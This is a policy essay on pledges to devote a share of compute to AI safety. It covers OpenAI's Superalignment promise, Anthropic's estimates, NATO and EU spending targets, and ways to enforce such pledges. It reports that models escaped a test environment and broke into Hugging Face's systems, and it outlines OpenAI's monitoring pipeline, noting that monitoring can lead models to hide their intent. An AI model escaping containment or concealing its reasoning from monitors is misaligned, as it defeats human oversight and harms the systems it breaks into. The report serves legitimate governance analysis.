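Gan's full model supports the floor. It limits how much service customers may lose and puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent. Taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers that to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But this result depends on assumptions about how chips produce safety knowledge and how that knowledge reduces the hazard, and people who want a cap doubt those assumptions. If extra chips produce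 less knowledge than Gan assumes, the floor loses most of its benefit, while the cap still provides extra time.

### What would count as evidence

Supporters of a floor on safety spending and supporters of a cap on capability research would both accept an audited account of a lab's chips as evidence that it is keeping its promise, but the cap needs a more complete account. Suppose a lab with 100 declared units secretly does capability research on another 10. If it reported a safety share of 25 percent to meet a 25 percent floor, the true share would be 23 percent, a small miss. If it reported a capability share of 15 percent to meet a 15 percent cap, the true share would also be 23 percent, far over the limit. Someone who prefers a risk ceiling would want to see the assessors turn a lab down and the lab stop, because if every model passed, outsiders could not tell whether the assessors were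 strict or would approve anything.

Whether the spending is real matters most for a floor on safety spending, because its supporters have to show that the chips went to research that makes models safer and that the lab wouldn't have done anyway. Supporters of a cap on capability research only have to show that other compute did little to improve the models. Dean and Larsen say that the exact definition of capability research isn't that important as long as this holds. Independent measurements of how fast the models improve would be a reasonable check. A risk ceiling doesn't depend on spending, so a lab that stayed under the limit with 1 percent of its compute on safety would comply.

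It is hardest to show that any of these rules lowers risk. The best evidence for a floor on safety compute would be safety methods that came out of the extra compute and kept working on stronger models. Supporters of a cap on capability research could point to dangerous capabilities that arrived later than forecasters expected, but they would also have to show that someone used the time well. A ceiling on risk would be more credible if independent assessors reached similar estimates from the same evidence. If one assessor put a lab's monthly risk at 0.3 percent and another at 5 percent, a regulator could still enforce a ceiling using the average, but there would be little reason to trust that number.

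## What labs and governments have pledged and spent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI set up a research group called the Superalignment team. It had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than any person, which means getting them to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". There is a long public record of what happened after this pledge.

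Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and led the team. Leike added on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the post did not give enough detail to determine how much compute that was.

### What the promise covered

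The post is ambiguous about who would get the compute. Its first paragraph announces the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so most readers would assume the compute was for that team. Further down, OpenAI describes the team as its main bet in basic research but says "we expect many teams to contribute". Under that wording, another group at OpenAI could use some of the compute without breaking the promise.

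The post is clearer about the purpose of the chips, which was "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to address risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice would therefore not have counted toward the 20 percent.

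"Secured to date" means the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the pledge sound like a fifth of all the compute the company would acquire by 2027.

The post also didn't give a schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* investigation, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

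### What a fifth of the 2023 compute is worth

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and its total tripled every year, which is close to the growth Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025. It would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 altogether. The table shows what share of each year's compute would go to alignment under four readings of the pledge.

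| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units (20%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for all four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units (2%) |
| A fifth of one year's compute in 2023, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units (0.5%) |
| The same amount, with 2 units a year at first and 14 in the last year | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 units (0.5%) |

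The most generous reading of the pledge is worth 40 times as much as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the reading in the first row, though many people probably understood the pledge that way. That reading would make it an enormous commitment today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have been 2 to 3 percent of the world's.

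The last two rows require very little compute. A lab that never made a pledge but gave alignment a steady 1 percent of its compute would use 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over the four years, for a total of 40, twice what those two rows require.

Counting chips already on order would make the promise larger. If OpenAI had signed contracts by July 2023 for all of its second-year chips but none for later years, its secured compute would be 100 units in the first year and 300 in each of the next three, or 1,000 in total. A fifth of that is 200 units, which is 5 percent of the 4,000 it would have over the four years.

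Slower growth in compute would also help. If compute doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 chips would still be 2.5 percent of the total in the fourth year. Epoch AI expects that growth at the top labs could slow within a few years, once they use so much of the world's compute that they can't expand much faster than chip production. But that would come too late to make much difference to a pledge that ends in July 2027.

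### The refused requests

The team's allocation seems to have been small from the beginning. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI divided its chips among teams in a budget it revised every quarter, and it allotted the Superalignment team far less than the promised share.

Researchers who needed more chips between budget meetings could ask for what OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back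 its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and after Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get chips after that, while another said the problem had existed from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its share. If a public promise still needs a powerful executive to defend it at every budget meeting, it gives a team much less protection than supporters of ring-fenced budgets expect.

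Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company disbanded their team, which had existed for ten months, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. Some sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, since the company's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and was removing it. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but Leike's account under his own name supports the main point.

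A more precise figure came out two years later, in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, the investigation found that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, and on its oldest hardware.

The team's share of computing power was even smaller than its share of chips because its chips were older. If it had 2 percent of the chips, and each was a third as fast as the others, it had about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

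An allocation of 1 to 2 percent in the first year fits only the last row of the table, in which most of the compute arrives at the end. OpenAI refused the team's requests without giving it a schedule and then closed the team, so the company would be hard to believe if it said it had been saving most of the compute for later.

### OpenAI's side

On July 22, 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and what steps it was taking to do so. If it did not plan to, they asked what the real percentage was. The senators left out the pledge's cutoff date, so they described a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

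Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon said the company would keep its promise over multiple years. In the letter, he described the promise as dedicating to AI safety at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "had secured", and said the company had always meant it for safety work across OpenAI rather than for one team. In his answer about the pledge, Kwon did not say what percentage OpenAI was actually using for safety.

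After the resignations, OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research division. Its explanation is fair, since the 2023 post did say that many teams would contribute, and a company can reasonably move alignment researchers closer to the people who build its models. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the move might have merit but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

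In their response to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also defended a change of method, putting more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to make later models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and thought evidence from real systems should guide the work. A lab that believes this might honestly conclude that a separate team with a fifth of the chips was the wrong way to pursue safety.

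Kwon's letter also broadened what counted toward the promise. The 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, on top of existing safety work. A promise for "AI safety" in general could include much of that existing work, so OpenAI could meet it without adding anything. Tech Brew reported that Altman told *The New Yorker* OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which suggests an even broader category.

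Whether OpenAI has broken its promise therefore depends on whether the promise was to the Superalignment team or to the whole company. Evidence from Kahn and *The New Yorker* indicates that OpenAI did not give the team a fifth of its 2023 compute. It may still meet the literal pledge to the whole company, or may already have met it. The four years don't end until July 2027, and if OpenAI's compute triples each year, 20 units would be only 0.7 percent of its compute in the final year. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many chip-hours it has used on superintelligence alignment since July 2023, and the senators gave it a good opportunity to start.

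### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, but the estimate is not a spending pledge. According to IT之家, the share was about 12 percent when Anthropic counted only research and development done by AI. Large training runs probably explain some of the difference, because they use many chips but involve little research by AI agents.

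Anthropic called its estimate conservative because it excluded work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute for safeguard classifiers. Another lab might have counted both. One would expect a company trying to look as generous as possible to include them, although a low first figure also makes it easier to report an improvement later.

If research and development took about 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety's 6 percent share of research compute would be a little over 4 percent of the total. That is still several times the 0.7 percent of its compute that OpenAI would need in the fourth year of its pledge if it reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips throughout.

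One week is also a short time to measure. If safety research uses 6 units of compute and other research uses 94, and a big training run then finishes and frees 44 of those 94 units for customers, the safety share of research rises from 6 percent to almost 11 percent, though nobody has started a new safety project. A yearly average would smooth out most of these swings.

When Anthropic published the figures, it called its metrics prototypes and said that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. It said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors. It also expected the numbers to change if labs agreed to slow down together.

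*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the number of chips, but Anthropic decided which work to count as safety work.

### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

OpenAI gave a second figure of 20 percent in August 2026, which has little to do with the first. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On August 7, internal tests of a different model, Astra, produced such strong results that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help.

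OpenAI published its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its newest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources toward safety at the same time.

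Some of those resources went to a larger monitoring system, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes in detail. The system covers every use of Astra, and all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, can use tools. It works in steps:

- One part reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, while classifiers watch the model's internal state.
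- If either finds something suspicious, an automated investigator looks into it and can call in the safety, security and research teams.
- OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't clear the problem in that time.

OpenAI estimated that the system needs about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for monitored inference, the monitors need 2 more units, or about 2 percent of the new total of 102. If 30 units go to monitored inference, the monitors need 6 more, or between 5 and 6 percent of 106. Even if all 100 units went to monitored inference, the monitors would need only 20 more, or less than 17 percent of 120.

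Outsiders cannot do this calculation for OpenAI because the company has not said how much of its compute it monitors. It did say that the cost relates to internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers. The spending is therefore a sacrifice for OpenAI, which does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

Monitoring also differs from the work OpenAI promised to fund in 2023. It may catch a model trying to break out of a test environment, but it doesn't by itself teach anyone how to build a model that wouldn't try. OpenAI has found that this kind of monitoring "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and can lead a model to hide what it intends. If a lab's alignment research went badly, it could need more monitoring, and its safety spending would rise as a result.

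OpenAI increased its spending because of a break-in and a warning from its own tests, not to meet a percentage target. This is some evidence in favor of rules based on risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and said that pacing should give a lab enough time to reach a safety standard instead of imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. Anthropic said at about the same time that its own safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause.

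### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For the other large American labs, there are estimates of total compute but not of the compute used for safety. Epoch AI tracks the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, use for research, training and running models. Its estimates combine these uses, so they can't show whether Google DeepMind, for example, puts 1 percent or 10 percent of its compute into safety. The labs gave CBS News no figures.

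Counting safety researchers would not be a reliable way to estimate safety spending, because one lab might employ many people who study models with little compute, while another runs a few expensive experiments.

### Public budgets and NVIDIA's gift

Governments have mostly funded AI safety in fixed sums. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. For 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute's US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government set this initial funding as a percentage of its AI spending.

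The American sum, $10 million, was far below the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for public funders. It would be a third of a $30 million research budget, but the National Science Foundation alone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI research. The comparison is a little unfair, because other agencies also pay for research that makes AI safer or more reliable. A government that adopted such a target would first have to find all of that work and decide how much of it counted.

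In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British AI safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. The work involves Imperial College, the BOLD project led by Oxford University, and the SOFAIR project led by University College London. The researchers will study the safety of AI agents, the security of models that anyone can download, and defences against real-world threats.

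Because this pledge specifies an amount, it avoids the argument over "a fifth of what". It also specifies a period and names some of the recipients, who are outside the company and can complain if the computing capacity never arrives. But the amount won't grow if NVIDIA does. And because NVIDIA is giving computing capacity instead of money, a university can't use the donation to hire the researchers who would run the experiments.

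The value also depends on the price of the computing, which nobody outside the deal knows. British cloud companies will supply it, but NVIDIA has not yet settled which ones or on what terms. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would pay for about 2,850 chips running continuously. At $4, it would pay for only about 1,430, and NVIDIA could still report giving the full $250 million.

Along with the pledge, EconoTimes reports NVIDIA's plan to invest in five British startups. One works on models for brain diseases and another on correcting errors in quantum computers. Neither project belongs in a total of spending on AI safety.

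## National targets for research and defence

AI labs have made too few spending pledges, and too recently, to show what makes one succeed. Governments have made them for decades, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The European Union has missed both deadlines for its research and development (R&D) target. Britain reached a similar target largely because its statisticians began counting research they had previously missed. Every NATO member with armed forces met the alliance's defence target in 2025, though only three had met it in 2014.

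### Europe's 3 percent

In March 2002, EU leaders met in Barcelona and agreed to raise spending on R&D and innovation "with the aim of approaching 3% of GDP by 2010". They wanted to close the gap with the EU's main competitors, according to the extract from their conclusions in Times Higher Education's *Research and frontier technologies, education* (2002). The EU had spent about 1.9 percent in 2000. Member states later set national targets, but meeting all of them would have brought the EU to only about 2.6 percent by 2010.

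R&D spending reached 2.0 percent of GDP, according to *Expenditure in R&D in the Basque Country in relation to GDP* (2012), a release from Eustat, the Basque statistics office. EU leaders kept the 3 percent target for 2020, missed it again, and renewed it for the end of the decade.

| Year | EU research spending, share of GDP | Countries at 3 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.0% | Finland, Sweden, Denmark |
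| 2020 | 2.3% | Five, led by Belgium and Sweden |
| 2024 | 2.2% | Sweden, Belgium, Austria, Finland, Germany, Denmark |
| 2025 | 2.2% | Six, led by Sweden and Austria |

The 2024 figures come from Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures from The Brussels Times' *EU research spending hits €422b but stagnates against economic growth* (2026).

Research spending fell by €1 billion in 2020, but rose from 2.2 to 2.3 percent of GDP because the pandemic shrank the economy faster, as Romania Insider's *Romania invests 0.5% of GDP for R&D* (2021) explains. A country can therefore move closer to this kind of target during a recession even if it spends less on research.

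Economic growth lowers research spending as a share of GDP unless spending keeps pace. Between 2015 and 2025, EU research spending rose by 63 percent, from €258.7 billion to €422 billion, but its share of GDP rose by only 0.1 percentage points because GDP grew almost as fast. When leaders renewed the target, Science|Business' *EU R&D spending hits 2.3% of GDP as economies shrink during pandemic* (2021) reported that reaching it would require spending to grow more than twice as fast as in the previous decade.

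The EU has not reached its target of spending 3 percent of GDP on research and development. The European Commission now estimates that it needs an extra €560 billion to do so by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* (2026). This is presumably the total up to 2030, since closing the gap at 2025's level of GDP would cost about €150 billion a year.

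### Other people's money

Under the Barcelona agreement, two thirds of the new investment was to come from the private sector. Going from 1.9 to 3 percent takes 1.1 percentage points, so companies, which had promised nothing, would have had to supply about 0.7 of them.

In 2025, EU governments budgeted €130.2 billion for R&D, or 0.69 percent of GDP, according to Portugal Global's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*. To close the gap by themselves, they would have to more than double those budgets, and companies would have to keep up their own research instead of letting public money replace it.

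The comparison with the United States also suggests that the EU's shortfall comes from low business spending. In 2020, governments in both the US and the EU funded research worth around 0.7 percent of GDP, according to World Commerce Review's *Reforming EU innovation policy*. Businesses spent 2.3 percent of GDP in the US but only 1.2 percent in the EU. If European businesses had matched American ones, the EU would have passed 3 percent that year.

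The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared large companies by the share of sales they spend on R&D. It split the gap between Europe and America into an intrinsic part, which comes from companies spending less than others in the same industry, and a structural part, which comes from having a different mix of industries. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that European companies are less interested in research than their American rivals.

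Suppose carmakers spend 5 percent of their sales on research and software companies spend 15 percent. An economy that gets 80 percent of its sales from cars and 20 percent from software averages 7 percent. An economy with those proportions reversed averages 13 percent, although companies in each industry spend the same share of sales in both economies.

JRC's *Where the EU stands vis-à-vis the USA and China?* (2022) found that differences in industrial structure explain why Europe fell further behind America in corporate research between 2012 and 2021. EU companies led the world in car research, but US companies spent 10.6 times as much as EU companies on research in software and computer services. A European government can subsidise research or offer tax relief, but it can't mandate a software industry by 2030.

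This makes 3 percent an odd target for an individual country. In *Europe's R&D*, the economist van Pottelsbergh questioned whether targets for business research make economic sense when countries specialise in different industries. A country that specialises in tourism, for example, would have to move people into other industries to meet the target.

Lack of control is only partly an excuse, however. Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026) covers the spending that governments do control, which grew only about as fast as total research spending and barely moved as a share of GDP. Belgium's research spending rose from 2.0 percent of GDP in 2010 to 3.3 percent in 2025, so a country can change a good deal in fifteen years.

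No government has faced a penalty for falling short, and the latest proposal would not introduce one. The European Commission's *ERA ACT* page describes a law, proposed on December 2, 2026, that would require member states to write multi-year research investment plans but would only encourage them to spend more. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a response from an alliance of research institutes, points out that the Commission acknowledges the 3 percent ambition without setting binding national targets.

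### How Britain reached 2.4 percent

In 2017, Britain set a target of spending 2.4 percent of GDP on R&D. Like the EU's target, it covered business research, so the government faced the same problem. In September 2022, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that businesses had been doing far more research than it had thought.

The ONS (2022) raised its estimates of business research by £15.0 billion for 2018, £15.6 billion for 2019 and £16.1 billion for 2020. *Business R&D investment is over £15bn a year higher than we thought*, from the employers' group CBI, gives the 2020 estimate as £26.9 billion before the revision and £43 billion after it, an increase of 60 percent. In November the ONS raised the estimate slightly more. *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief* (Science|Business, 2022) reported that the full revision added £17.1 billion to the old estimate for 2020,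 bringing it to £44 billion.

The British economy produced about £2.1 trillion in 2020, so the September revision alone amounted to nearly 0.8 percent of GDP, enough to take a country from just over 1.6 percent to 2.4 percent. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Revised business R&D statistics* concluded that Britain might already have reached its target. In *R&D in UK economic strategy*, Fitzner, the chief economist of the ONS, also took the revisions as a sign that government targets were being met.

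The evidence suggests that the ONS revision was an honest correction, although some suspicion is reasonable when a government misses a target and then finds that it has met it. The ONS survey had covered very few small and medium-sized businesses, even though these made up a growing share of the companies claiming tax relief for research. The revision changed which companies the ONS counted rather than relabelling other activities as research.

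Tax claims also provided an outside check. HMRC, the tax authority, put business research at £38.1 billion for the 2020–21 tax year, which shares nine months with the calendar year 2020. The old ONS estimate was about £11 billion lower, and the September estimate about £5 billion higher. The old estimate was hard to reconcile with the tax claims, though the claims are an imperfect check, because a company that wants relief has a reason to describe ordinary work as research, and HMRC makes an allowance for fraud and error.

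The ONS also acted as though it had found an embarrassing mistake. It revised earlier years as well as the latest one, so the new figures didn't show a sudden rise in research that ministers could claim credit for. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on quality assessment* (2024) records that the ONS itself asked the regulator to suspend the official quality label on its detailed estimates. ONS officials answered questions from MPs on the Science and Technology Committee.

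The first, interim correction scaled up the old results. The ONS then redesigned the survey for 2022, as its *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* explains. Cyprus Mail's *UK R&D may be worth far more than currently estimated* (2024) reported that the survey now takes responses from 38,500 businesses, up from 5,400.

Britain therefore hit its target through a statistical revision that added no researchers. The target had also lost much of its purpose. Politicians had chosen 2.4 percent because Britain seemed to do too little research, and part of that apparent shortage was due to a sampling error. They could have set a higher target, but a government has less reason to do so when it has just learned it is doing well.

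CaSE also noted that Britain had apparently reached the desired level of research spending without any visible change in productivity growth, even though people had long blamed its weak productivity on low research spending. This may be because research in small companies benefits the rest of the economy less than research in large ones. If so, total research spending was never a good guide to productivity growth, even when the ONS measured it correctly.

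AI labs' first estimates of their safety spending will probably need corrections of this kind. Counting mixed work differently could change Anthropic's 6 percent figure by several percentage points. A lab that promised 10 percent might therefore meet its target by changing its method, without spending any more on safety. For readers to judge whether such a change was a correction or an excuse, the lab would have to recalculate its earlier years with the new method and publish both sets of figures, as the ONS did.

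### NATO's 2 percent

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member country should spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. According to NATO, national leaders turned this guideline into a pledge at their 2014 Wales summit, after Russia annexed Crimea. Governments pay for their armed forces directly, so no ally could blame its mix of industries for missing the target.

That was not enough to make them comply. According to Defence Matters, only three allies met the guideline in 2014, eight years after their ministers had agreed to it. In June 2024, NATO expected 23 of its 32 members to meet it that year. In its annual report for 2025, NATO said all members had reported spending at least 2 percent. Iceland has no armed forces and is exempt (Euronews, 2025).

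Defence spending by Canada and the European allies rose from 1.40 percent of their combined GDP in 2014 to 1.99 percent in 2024. NATO found that their spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by 106 percent between 2014 and 2025, and by 20 percent in 2025 alone. Growth therefore averaged between 5 and 6 percent a year up to 2024, and 2025 accounts for about a third of the total increase.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 are competing explanations for the rise in NATO defence spending. Aris (2026), in *All Nato members reach 2% GDP defence spending for the first time*, argues that nearly everyone ignored the 2014 pledge until Trump demanded more. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* (2026) adds that Trump hinted the US might leave the alliance. The jump in 2025 fits that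 account, but budgets take time to grow, so some of that year's spending must have come from decisions governments made soon after the invasion.

The three countries that spent the most on defence in 2025, as a share of GDP, all border Russia: Poland at 4.3 percent, Lithuania at 4 percent and Latvia at 3.74 percent. They went so far past the 2 percent target that it can't have had much to do with their spending. In the terms used for AI labs, the target's additionality in these countries was close to zero.

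Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania all reported exactly 2 percent. Most of them are far from the Russian border, and five governments are unlikely to have reached the same number by each assessing its own military needs. They seem to have spent, or counted as defence, just enough to stop the complaints. The target probably did raise their spending, but only after American pressure made them care about it.

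The two causes also reinforced each other. An American threat to withdraw matters more when Russia is fighting a war in Europe. Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* describes the US position that European allies should ultimately take primary responsibility for the continent's conventional defence. The war probably did most to raise spending in the countries near Russia, and US pressure probably did most in those that had lagged, but this cannot be tested because both causes were present in 2025.

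### The looser 1.5 points

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to a much higher target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5 percentage points are for core defence and 1.5 for broader defence and security. The second category includes protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the arms industry.

NATO defines core defence spending fairly strictly, excluding civil defence and payments for war damage. The broader category includes some spending of this kind. An ally that spends 2 percent on core defence needs another 3 points to reach 5 percent. If it can identify 1.5 points of existing spending on roads, ports and cybersecurity that qualifies for the broader category, it will close half the gap without changing what it spends.

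Governments quickly saw that they might count civilian projects towards defence spending targets. In 2025, Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count because it could carry troops. Most bridges can carry troops, so this test does little to separate defence spending from other infrastructure spending. AI labs have the same difficulty classifying research that serves both safety and capabilities.

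Spain objected to the core part of the target. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that Spain could provide the forces NATO needed from it for 2.1 percent of GDP, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that it would take 3.5 percent. Sánchez was asking NATO to judge Spain by its outputs, which is reasonable in principle but also convenient for a country that was spending 2 percent.

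More money doesn't guarantee more defence, either. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, found that allies were generally moving towards the new targets, but listed the cancellation of a joint European combat aircraft and a German frigate project as setbacks. It also noted that many official sources expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO well before the 2035 deadline, so an ally could meet the target on time but too late to face that threat.

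### Which conditions hold for AI labs

Control over spending is the condition that labs meet most easily, because a lab decides what runs on its own chips, much as a government decides its defence budget. A lab that misses its target therefore can't use the EU's best excuse, which is that it doesn't control most of the spending. But control doesn't make success likely. Most NATO members missed the 2 percent target for years while controlling their defence budgets, and OpenAI controlled its chips when its leaders refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

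A target for the whole industry would recreate the EU's problem. Suppose two labs of equal size devote 10 percent and 2 percent of their compute to safety, for a combined share of 6 percent. If the second lab triples in size while the first stays the same size, the combined share falls to 4 percent, though neither lab has changed its own share. A government that wanted a fixed share would do better to set it for each lab, as NATO does for each ally.

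A fixed share is also harder for a lab to maintain than for a country, because labs grow faster. An ally whose economy grows by 2 percent needs to spend only 2 percent more on defence to maintain its share, but a lab has to triple its safety compute if its total compute triples in a year.

The shared threat is much weaker for labs than for countries. A country that fears Russia becomes safer by buying weapons, so its fear gives it a reason to meet the spending target. Labs may all fear losing control of AI, but they also fear falling behind each other. After the Hugging Face break-in, the closest equivalent to an invasion so far, OpenAI slowed down but Anthropic did not. An incident that frightened every lab at once might have a larger effect, but it would be terrible to rely on one.

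Labs also face little of the peer pressure that worked in NATO. The United States accounts for about 60 percent of the alliance's defence spending, and the other members depend on its protection. No AI lab has comparable leverage over its competitors. A lab could embarrass a rival by criticising it for spending too little on safety, but the rival could reply that the critic was protecting its market share.

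Published yearly figures are the easiest condition to create. Defence ministries report their spending to NATO under an agreed definition, and NATO takes economic data from outside bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. AI labs have no agreed definition of safety spending and don't report it regularly. Publication alone wouldn't be enough, since the EU has published its research share every year and still missed its target. But Trump could single out the allies spending less than 2 percent of GDP only because NATO had published the figures, and nobody can yet do the same to an AI lab.

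## What could make a lab's share binding

A lab gets most of the benefit of a safety pledge when it announces it, because the announcement pleases regulators and helps with hiring. Announcing the pledge uses no chips, but later the lab has to hold back the chips it promised to safety whenever a product team wants them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere about their 2023 pledge and still found a more urgent use for the chips every quarter.

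The temptation to cut the safety share grows with a lab's total compute. If a lab starts with 100 units and triples its total every year, a 20 percent share is 20 units in the first year and 180 in the third, when few people remember the announcement.

Suppose a lab gains *G* by breaking its promise, someone detects and proves the breach with probability *p*, and the breach then costs the lab *F*. A lab that cares only about money will keep the promise if *p* × *F* exceeds *G*. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute and gives safety 10 percent instead of the promised 20 frees $1 billion worth of compute. If it has an even chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it.

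Both *p* and *F* are small for a share that a lab has only announced. The lab wrote the definitions, so it can usually find a reading under which it has complied. If critics prove a breach, the lab gets some bad press and perhaps loses a few researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the US Senate in September that labs' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for a spending share.

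### Laws against false statements

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers. But a broken promise isn't necessarily a deception. The government would generally have to show that the lab never intended to keep the promise and that the promise mattered to customers. The second may be hard to show, because few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget.

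Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares. Investors who sue over a false statement have to show that it cost them money. That may be hard to show when a lab has spent less on safety than it promised, because the news might raise the share price if the chips went to something more profitable. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, so it is more likely than investors to enforce the promise.

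Both kinds of law work better against claims about the past, such as "safety research used 20 percent of our compute last quarter," because these are either true or false, while "we will devote 20 percent to safety" is an intention. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish their compute split every two weeks or so, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from the work they don't count as capability research. They expect liability for false figures to prompt internal checks, since the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying. That would raise *p*, but only for labs that misreport their share.

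### A share in a published framework

California's SB 53 could make a lab's share binding more directly. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If a lab included a 20 percent safety share in its framework and fell short, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty without having to show that the lab had lied.

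However, the law doesn't require any lab to include a share in its framework. A lab that has included one can remove it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the lab in the example gains by falling short.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

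### Charters, contracts and donated chips

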